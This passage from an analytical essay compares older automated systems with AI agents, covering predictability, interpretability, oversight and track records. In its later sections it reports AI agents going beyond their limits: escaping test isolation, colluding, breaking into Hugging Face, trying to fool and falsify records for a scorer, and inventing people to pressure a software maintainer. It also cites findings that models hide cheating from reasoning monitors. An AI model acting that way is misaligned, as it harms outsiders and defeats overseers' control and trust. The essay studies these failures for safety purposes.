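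The rule can make the program sell faster even when no new long-term buyer has appeared, though it looks harmless because it sells more only when the market is busier. Suppose that traders exchange 50,000 contracts in a minute, so the program aims to sell 4,500 in the next. If the firms that buy these quickly resell them to one another, the volume might rise to 80,000, and the program would then aim to sell 7,200. The regulators' staff described high-speed trading firms passing contracts back and forth in much this way. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed.

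Most of these programs seem to have behaved normally. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) compared records of every E-mini trade that day with records from the previous three days, and found that the most active high-speed traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Someone who had watched these firms from Monday to Wednesday could have predicted fairly well how they would trade on Thursday, but would not have foreseen the crash.

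For almost five years, nobody in particular took the blame for the 2010 flash crash. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In April 2015, Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader who worked partly from his home in west London, was arrested. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to make supply or demand look greater than it is. One of Sarao's programs placed a block of very large sell orders a few price steps away from the best price and moved them when the market moved, so they hardly ever traded.

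According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao ran this program for more than four hours on the day of the crash. The program modified its orders over 81,000 times, and those orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini market. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The CFTC linked that imbalance to a sudden shortage of willing buyers, which it said contributed to the crash, along with other events.

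That does not go as far as saying that Sarao caused the crash. He cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall. The facts he agreed to in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) include extensive spoofing on 6 May 2010 but do not mention causing a crash, and the spoofing charge he pleaded guilty to concerned a day in March 2014. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

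Researchers who have studied the data also disagree about the cause. Aldrich and colleagues examined every change to the E-mini's list of orders, to the millisecond. They found almost no relationship between orders as far from the best price as Sarao's and later price changes, and judged it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused the crash. In their view, the large sale, made when traders were already nervous, was enough to explain it. But Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, used a formula fitted to about 400,000 earlier orders to calculate that a sale of that size should have lowered the price by 0.61 per cent, whereas the market fell by 5.12 per cent. They suggest that the unusual speed of the selling may have made the fall worse.

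Another explanation is that arbitrage broke down. Arbitrage traders buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which keeps prices in different markets together. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, two researchers reported that prices had drifted apart across trading venues just before the crash, and that the first stocks affected were the first to crash. Their paper, *The Flash Crash*, calls this evidence "suggestive". Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that public reports of trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 began arriving late as the crash started. They could not tell whether the delay had frightened traders away or had only resulted from the rush of trading.

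These disputes may never be settled, because nobody can rerun that afternoon's trading and the researchers never had the specifications of the trading programs. Aldrich and colleagues conceded that Sarao's orders could have mattered if some of those programs had been watching for orders far from the best price, and that nobody can now disprove this. Each firm could presumably have read its own code, but no outsider could read every firm's.

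A market isn't quite a fair test of the claim about older systems, because it is made up of many systems. Someone can say that Robodebt's rule was easy to read without thinking the same of a stock exchange. Still, institutions often run their programs alongside other people's programs, and a fixed rule is much less predictable there than it looks when read on its own.

### Qantas Flight 72

A single aircraft is a better test. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and published its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011).

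MCAS, on the 737 MAX, acted on a single reading of the angle of attack. The A330 was better protected because its flight control computers compared readings from three separate units. They normally used the average of the first two, but if one of those two differed sharply from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. This dealt very well with an isolated false reading, but if a unit sent one false reading and then another 1.2 seconds later, the false value could get through. On Flight 72, one unit intermittently sent readings of about 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2, and the computers pushed the nose down in response.

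The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours. The computers had followed their algorithm correctly, but its designers had not fully considered what would happen if false readings came in quick succession. Airbus used peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations when it developed the system in 1991 and 1992, and none of them revealed this gap.

The ATSB never found out what made the unit go wrong. Its processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so the flight computers received some other measurement labelled as the angle of attack. Investigators considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and thought each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but there was not enough evidence to tell. The ATSB acknowledged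 that it could not reconstruct all the false data, because the unit sent out the angle of attack 16 times a second and the flight recorder sampled it only once a second.

Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the ATSB said passengers could be confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. The maker of the faulty unit did not know the exact mechanism of the fault, so it could do little more than improve the unit's ability to detect the problem. The written algorithm did not make the aircraft predictable, but it let engineers find the gap in it afterwards and close it.

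### Auditable but not corrected

A system is auditable only in the sense that somebody could find the reason for a result. Several people checked Robodebt's averaging rule against the law and correctly concluded that it was unlawful.

Government lawyers had doubted the method before the scheme began. In 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against Centrelink's decisions, overturned debts because an average did not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. One of them, the law professor Terry Carney, explained in his rulings why the method had no basis in the Social Security Act. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz reached much the same view in draft advice for the Department of Social Services.

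The royal commission examined why none of this stopped the scheme. The government did not appeal the tribunal's rulings to a higher level, where decisions were public. The tribunal did not publish its first-level social security decisions, and each settled only one case, so the Department of Human Services could drop one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. The Department of Social Services left the Clayton Utz advice as a draft. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful, and the commission found that officials had misled his office. The scheme continued until late 2019.

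Robodebt's simple rule saved the tribunal members a lot of effort, but they still had no power over the next case. Even if an AI system were just as easy to understand, a department could ignore the people who had examined it. People who cite the openness of older systems as a safeguard often credit the software with protection that institutions failed to provide.

### Why a language model's answers vary

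Critics of AI often begin by noting that a language model may give different answers to the same question. Most of this variation is deliberate. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

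Suppose that an agent deciding a benefit claim has only two possible next tokens, "grant" and "refuse", and that the score for "grant" is higher by *d*. The probability of "grant" is then

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. If *d* is 1 and *T* is 1, the model chooses "grant" about 73 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of identical claimants would get a refusal. At a temperature of 0.5 the figure rises to 88 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, and chance should disappear.

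In practice some variation remains, because computers keep a limited number of digits, and the order in which they add numbers can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model does billions of additions, and a tiny discrepancy can decide which of two nearly equal scores is higher. The order of the additions can change with how many other requests the server is handling at the time.

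Engineers can also remove this variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab set a model's temperature to zero and asked it 1,000 times about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on how many requests the server was handling, all 1,000 responses were identical, although the model ran more slowly.

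A language model can be deterministic if its operators are willing to pay for it. An investigator could then rerun a disputed claim and get the original decision, as nobody could for the Flash Crash, provided that the agency had kept the same model and all of its input.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be unpredictable. An official who has seen it grant a claim knows that it will grant an identical one, but real claimants do not send identical letters. Sclar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), found that changing only the layout of questions, such as the spacing and punctuation between parts, could change one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That model was small and is now old, and current ones are probably much less sensitive to layout. Still, there is no rule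 an official could read to learn which differences between two letters will matter.

The Feynman answers also show that variation can be harmless, since Queens is in New York City and both versions were right. A model that words its letters differently but always reaches the correct decision would be more useful to a benefits agency than one that makes the same mistake every time.

### How aviation checks its software

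Aviation has the strictest tradition of checking software against a written specification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the main standard, DO-178C, which replaced a 1992 version in 2011. The standard sets five levels of rigour according to how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, engineers must connect four layers of description: what the whole system must do, what the software must do, how the software will do it in detail, and the code.

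An inspector must be able to trace each requirement, such as "ignore a reading that differs sharply from the other two", to the code that carries it out and the test that checks it, and to trace any piece of code back to the requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement counts as a defect even if it works correctly. Knight's trading software was not subject to this standard, but an inspector applying it would have had to ask why Power Peg was still on the servers in 2012.

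This method finds differences between the code and the requirements, but it is much worse at finding requirements that are wrong. When MCAS received a false reading, it did what Boeing had designed it to do, and Robodebt's software averaged people's incomes as officials intended. The gap in the A330's algorithm was also in the design. Specifications are valuable partly because people can criticise them before anyone gets hurt, but this prevents harm only if someone notices what is wrong.

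Engineers cannot trace a requirement to specific code in a neural network, the kind of program language models run on, because the network's behaviour comes from trained numerical settings called weights. They can still write a requirement, such as that a camera system must recognise a runway, but training spreads the work of meeting it across a great many weights. They therefore cannot identify which weights carry out the requirement, or which requirement a single weight serves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the problem with an industry partner, and Zietsman quotes their conclusion that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic".

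Zietsman attributes much of the difficulty of certifying AI to its being non-deterministic, which seems to be the kind of mistake that the four-way distinction helps to avoid. A runway detector with fixed weights can give the same output for the same picture every time, but its weights would still be impossible to trace to requirements. If varying output were the real obstacle, the method that Thinking Machines Lab used would have solved the certification problem.

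Regulators and standards bodies are trying to build a different kind of evidence. According to Zietsman, EASA has proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). In 2026, the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, were still developing a joint standard, ED-324, with a target date of December. Under ED-324, developers would fully define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, record where its training data and model came from, and show that its performance stays within statistical limits. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue learning in use, and favoured starting with lower-risk applications.

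Some systems may work well even when no one can predict each result. A casino can forecast a year's roulette takings quite accurately without knowing where the ball will land on any spin, and a runway detector with a known error rate may be safe enough if pilots or other instruments catch the errors. But unlike inspecting how a system works, measuring its error rate depends on tests that resemble the conditions of use, and some dangerous combinations of conditions will be too rare to turn up in them.

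Zietsman proposes checking the written instructions that people give an AI system, because these stay fixed even if the output varies. He reports that 37 per cent of such documents fall below a quality threshold, although the threshold comes from a framework he developed and is promoting. Better instructions would be a specification in the ordinary sense, but nobody could trace the model's behaviour back to them.

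### What can people inspect in a current model?

A developer can look at every weight in its model, and so can anyone else if it publishes them, but nobody knows what most of the weights do. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns inside a model lead to a particular output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One group of internal patterns estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the last digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. This explanation was plausible but did not describe what had happened inside the model. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of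 the prompts they tried.

An agent's actions are much easier to inspect. An agency can log the agent's instructions, every document it opens, each use of a software tool and each message it sends. This log could be complete, whereas the A330's recorder kept only one angle-of-attack reading in 16. An investigator could use the log to establish, for example, that the agent had looked up the wrong person's tax record, which may be all the claimant needs to know. If the agent had the right record and still refused the claim, the log would show the refusal but not the reason for it.

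Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to provide the missing explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a second model reading this text caught a model cheating on programming tasks far more often than one that saw only its actions. This is an advantage over older systems such as flight computers, which did not produce a written account of their intentions.

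But a model's written reasoning can leave out what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so written reasoning may be a better guide to harder tasks, in which the model has to write out intermediate steps. The OpenAI researchers also found that when they trained a model not to write about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

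In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the written reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader could tell less from it about what the model was doing. An agency that monitors its AI agent by reading its reasoning could therefore lose some of that ability by moving to a newer model. Robodebt's averaging rule, by contrast, was as readable in 2019 as it had been in 2015.

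### Which part of the contrast survives

Determinism is a weak basis for distinguishing older systems from AI, because engineers can make a language model deterministic and an agency would still not know what it was going to decide. Most older systems were predictable on most days, as 28 million flight hours suggest, but they were not predictable on the days that people now cite. Anyone who argues that AI is unacceptable because it might surprise us has to explain why we accepted aircraft and stock markets that also surprised us.

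Older systems did differ from language models in having a written specification. Lawyers could object to Robodebt's rule before the department sent any letters, but a language model has no such rule for them to review. Investigators can still audit what an AI agent did, and sometimes part of why it did it, but they will usually have to do this case by case, as the tribunal did.

The same difference affects repairs. Once the ATSB's investigators understood the 1.2-second gap, Airbus could change that part of the algorithm, and other engineers could read the new version and see that the gap was gone. A developer who finds that a model mishandles students' payslips can retrain it and test it on more payslips. If the new model passes, the developer has good evidence about payslips like those tested, but can't point to a line of code that shows how the model will handle the rest.

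## What changes when the system pursues goals and can act in many domains?

The benefits agent imagined earlier could read records, write letters, and grant or refuse payments. Many AI agents have wider powers, and people often say that, unlike older automation, they pursue goals. Whether that is true depends on what counts as pursuing a goal, since people also use the phrase for autopilots, route planners and government departments.

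### An autopilot, a planner and a department

The simplest kind of autopilot holds an aircraft at 35,000 feet by measuring the altitude and moving the elevators, the control surfaces at the tail, in proportion to the difference from 35,000. If a gust lifts the aircraft by 100 feet, the autopilot lowers the nose a little, then reduces the correction to zero as the aircraft sinks back.

Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow made the classic case for calling such machines purposeful in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They argued that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which a machine uses its remaining distance from the goal to correct its next movement. By this definition, a torpedo that steers towards its target has a purpose of its own, while a gun can only be used for a person's purpose.

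Feedback of this kind holds a value steady, but it does not search for new ways to do so. If the elevators jam, the autopilot keeps sending them commands. A pilot might try adding thrust instead, because the pilot wants to gain altitude and knows more than one way to do it.

A planner can reach its goal in more than one way, because it compares possible actions by their predicted results. A satellite navigation device is a simple planner. It searches the roads on its map for the quickest route to an address, and if a road is closed, it searches again and may find a route that no programmer considered.

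Robodebt's software did neither of these things. The government wanted the savings, and officials removed mention of both averaging and the need for new legislation from the Cabinet proposal. The software had no part in this, and it would have gone on averaging incomes whether the scheme saved money or lost it. In the terms of the 1943 paper, it was like a gun, which people can use for a purpose but which has no goal of its own.

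One way to test whether a system pursues a goal is to block its usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another. Robodebt's software fails this test, though the department that used it passes. MCAS also fails. It repeated the same action when pilots countered it, pushing the nose down again after they had trimmed it up, but it could act only through the motor that moves the stabiliser. Once a crew cut the power to that motor, MCAS had no other way to lower the nose.

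Here, a system is "goal-directed" if it chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome and finds another way to reach that outcome when one is blocked. Testing for this requires knowing which alternatives the designers supplied. Knight Capital's order router could try a second exchange when the first had too few shares, but only because programmers had written that step. A navigation device can work out a new route that nobody wrote in advance. The definition describes only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the system wants anything or would pursue the same outcome next week.

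By this definition a navigation device is goal-directed, and hardly anyone is afraid of it, because all it can do is suggest roads.

### How a narrow interface limits harm

A system's interface is the set of channels through which it can affect anything else. Knight's router had one that mattered, which was sending orders to trading venues. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute, so the loss was approximately

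rate × time

and somebody who had stopped the router after ten minutes might have kept the loss near $100 million. The rate is only an average, since the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. But however long the router ran, it could not have deleted the firm's records or written to its customers.

A narrow interface limits the kind of harm a system can do more reliably than the amount. MCAS controlled only one surface of an aircraft, the stabiliser, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Even so, engineers could have worked out the worst that MCAS could do from the stabiliser's effect on the aircraft, without knowing anything about the software.

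For the same reason, the limit also works on a goal-directed system. Suppose Knight had replaced its router with an AI agent that could do nothing except send orders, and a separate device blocked orders beyond $1 million a minute. However ingenious the agent was, it could have committed the firm to at most $45 million in 45 minutes.

An agent that can write and run code may be able to add to its own interface. Code can do whatever the computer running it allows, including sending requests to other computers. If the agent finds a password, it can use the account it opens. If it persuades a person or another AI system to help, it can act through them as well.

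An agent that gains new channels as it runs can do damage at an increasing rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that each channel allows $1 million of damage a minute. A system with one channel does $45 million of damage in 45 minutes and $90 million in 90. An agent that starts with one channel and gains another every ten minutes does $125 million in 45 minutes and $450 million in 90. Doubling the time multiplies the agent's damage by 3.6, and nobody could have calculated the total in advance from its initial access.

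This matters only if agents do go looking for new channels when the permitted ones fail. In July 2026 some of them did.

### Two incidents in July 2026

The larger incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without access to the wider internet. From 8 July, many of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service intended for another purpose. They reached the internet, and on 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

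Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

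The tasks were, in effect, an unplanned blocked-route test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

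Within hours, some agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified weakness. But they had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They then spent much of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they had.

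Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Most carried on, and one explained that it did so because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of the records found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none that had alerted anyone.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the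 code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions.

The actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but the models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35, and the remaining five models took none. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 8 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would take such actions at work.

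### Do these agents have goals?

The agents in both incidents found new routes to an outcome, so they were goal-directed in the sense used here. It is much less clear that they have stable goals, meaning goals they would carry from one situation to another.

A sceptic can reasonably object to the test conditions. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In some runs it also set up the instructions wrongly, so that the agent concluded it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it still does not know how far they understood that the people they approached were real. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the safeguards in its public products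 would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but Wijk and colleagues also thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

Training may also explain a good deal. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", and the training also encouraged collaboration between agents. OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their test environment increasingly often during one of the model's training runs, and that the training reinforced this habit. A system that has learned to persist and to help other agents may do both when it shouldn't, even if it has no further aim.

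The agents also changed direction easily. Some abandoned their own tasks, and a few gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. When one agent paused because Hugging Face was outside its instructions, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI called the group "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Their behavior looks more like a readiness to adopt whatever goal the other agents were pursuing than like a fixed purpose.

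But faulty tests do not explain everything. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it. Many of OpenAI's agents had written down that they were out of bounds, so they had not simply misunderstood the rules. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls what AISI saw "genie behavior". The name fits the evidence fairly well, because a genie can grant a wish by terrible means without having any plans of its own. One of the investigators gave a more alarmed personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

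Tomašev and colleagues say that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden goals that they would pursue against their users' instructions, though they also cite laboratory experiments in which models reasoned about faking obedience. The Hugging Face records mostly fit the view that agents have no such goals. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their own actions, but almost always to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. This evidence is limited because there was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search it. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie.

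Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could give a model the same hard tasks with and without credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If the break-ins nearly vanish when that credit is available, pressure was probably the cause. If agents still collect access that no task requires, in office work as well as in security tests, a more lasting goal is the better explanation. Researchers could also tell agents, truthfully, that the scorer will accept the flag they already hold. An agent that was only trying to pass should hand it in and stop. Running each agent without contact with the others would show how much of the behaviour they had picked up from one another.

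METR has asked for inquiries that go further than its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of its questions, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded both questions. The investigators also could not experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

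Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whichever explanation is right, so an institution can decide whether to give an agent wide access without knowing which one is. The explanation matters more for what developers should do next. If pressure and training habits caused the intrusion, developers can give agents an acceptable way to fail and stop rewarding those habits. If an agent has a stable goal, blocking one route may only lead it to look for another.

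### Do permission limits and supervision still work?

Older systems were usually permitted to take a particular action, such as sending an order or moving a stabiliser. People who set up AI agents often permit the use of a tool instead, and one tool can serve many purposes. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download software, but the same access let them write to strangers. An agent also has, in effect, the permissions of anything that will act at its request. OpenAI's agents were granted less access, but they could send requests to an internal service that had its own internet connection.

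*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from action control, which governs what it may do when it acts. At AISI, action control would have allowed the download but blocked the message to a stranger. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, as well as finer limits on internet access.

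Somebody still has to decide beforehand which actions to allow. A list of forbidden actions works badly against a system that looks for other routes to its goal, because it will eventually try one that nobody thought to forbid. A short list of permitted actions is safer, but it gives up some of the flexibility that people wanted from an agent.

The difficulty grows when agents delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. If one agent passes part of a task to a second, which passes part of that to a third, each request may look harmless by itself even though the person who first assigned the task would have refused the result.

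The other old method is to have people watch the machine. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Sheridan had in mind physical systems with a clear ground truth, where the supervisor can find out whether the machine is doing its job. For example, a pilot can check an autopilot against the altimeter.

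Baum and colleagues instead imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a woman who leads a research group. If it answers 40 in an hour and she takes two minutes to check each answer, she needs 80 minutes to review that hour's work. If she reads only a monthly summary, she may learn too late that it sent unpublished results to a journalist.

Each answer may also look fine even when the overall result is wrong. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that responds to immediate reasons, braking and merging well, but ignores its driver's broader plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, OpenAI's agents were often very good at the next step but lost track of the task's purpose.

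*Anticipatory Human Oversight* proposes moving most of the supervisor's effort to before and after the agent acts. The research leader would write down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Later she would inspect what it had done and revise the rules. She would still plan, teach and learn, as Sheridan's supervisor does, but the agreed stopping conditions would replace continuous monitoring.

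This seems sensible for letters, but written rules did not restrain OpenAI's agents. ExploitGym's instructions told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked very hard to get around it. Baum and colleagues do list non-compliance among the ways their scheme can fail, and they want technical containment as well as rules. The agent must not be able to change that containment, which should be like the separate device that capped the imaginary trading agent's orders.

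### Agents that trade

Financial regulators already require such limits. The SEC's 2010 market access rule, which the SEC found Knight had broken, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. Brokers must generally keep these checks under their own direct and exclusive control. The European Union's MiFID II directive, which has applied since 2018, requires firms that use algorithmic trading to test and monitor their systems and set trading limits. It covers trading in which a computer algorithm decides matters such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement.

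Neither law was written for AI agents, but both can cover an agent that sends orders, because they apply to the firm whatever kind of program it uses. They suit an agent that can only send orders. If the agent could also edit the broker's limits, the checks would no longer be under the broker's exclusive control, and the firm would have a legal problem even if the agent had made no bad trades.

Gong argues that the risk to markets depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms connect and govern them. The factors in Gong's model include "execution coupling" (the link between an agent's decisions and the orders that follow), how much the agents differ from one another, and how much supervisors can see of what the agents do. Gong has not tested the full model against market data, but like Knight's loss, it draws attention to the point where a decision becomes an order. Tomašev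 and colleagues would put stricter controls there too, since they class financial trades as irreversible.

The 2010 rule and MiFID II have no specific provision for an AI agent that asks other agents to trade. Suppose a fund's agent may buy no more than $10 million of a company's shares through the fund's broker. It asks three other agents to each buy another $10 million for the fund through a different broker. Every broker sees an order within its limit, but the fund has bought $40 million of the shares. Only the fund can add up the four orders, and only if it knows that its agent asked the others to trade.

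## Does a good record justify more authority when the system can change?

Institutions often give a system more authority after it has worked well for a while. Suppose the benefits agency's AI agent at first only recommends a decision on each claim, and an officer checks the file and makes the final decision. After 3,000 claims the officers have found no mistakes, so a manager proposes letting the agent decide claims by itself. People have reasoned this way about autopilots, lifts and new employees, and statisticians can calculate fairly precisely how much a clean record supports.

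### What 3,000 clean decisions show

If the agent has the same probability *p* of making a mistake on every claim, the chance of *n* claims in a row without one is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1 per cent and *n* at 3,000, this comes to about 5 per cent. A higher error rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the agency can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. For any clean run of length *n*, the upper bound at this level of confidence is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting no deaths from new kinds of keyhole surgery. With the same confidence, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a risk above 3 per cent.

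Even a low upper bound on a system's error rate can allow a lot of harm. The Australian department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments. A record of 3,000 decisions without an error cannot rule out an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which would have meant mistakes affecting roughly 867 people.

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, the rule also requires independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability.

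The claims are not independent if they are too much alike. If 2,000 of the 3,000 claimants lost their jobs at the same factory and have nearly identical payslips, the agent's success with them shows little more than that it can handle claims from that factory. The claims are also not independent if one decision affects the next, as in AISI's tests, where later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

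Somebody has to find out which of the two outcomes occurred in each case. Under Robodebt, many people never answered the department's letters. If the department had counted every debt without a complaint as correct, it would have recorded a very high success rate. The benefits agency's record is more reliable because officers checked each file, although they may have checked less carefully after the first thousand.

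The last condition, a constant probability, requires the system and the conditions it works in to stay the same.

### Why testing was never enough for aircraft

For the most dangerous uses, a clean record was too weak as evidence long before anyone proposed giving authority to a language model. Aviation rules asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this demand isn't absurd, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

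Nobody can confirm such a low failure rate by testing before a system enters service. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is very little to base an estimate on.

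Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no earlier opinion should expect. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and only a one in ten chance of another 9,000.

Real use adds up hours faster than testing, but still not enough to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. The ATSB knew of no other case like Qantas Flight 72 in more than 28 million flight hours. Even if all those hours had passed without a failure, the 3/*n* rule would have supported only a rate below about one in nine million hours, a limit roughly a hundred times higher than one in a billion.

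Engineers mostly worked around this problem rather than solving it. Aviation certifiers relied on the design and code checks described earlier, without putting a number on the software's reliability. Under British guidance for nuclear power stations, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they also needed separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini also favoured simple designs that differed as little as possible from ones people already trusted.

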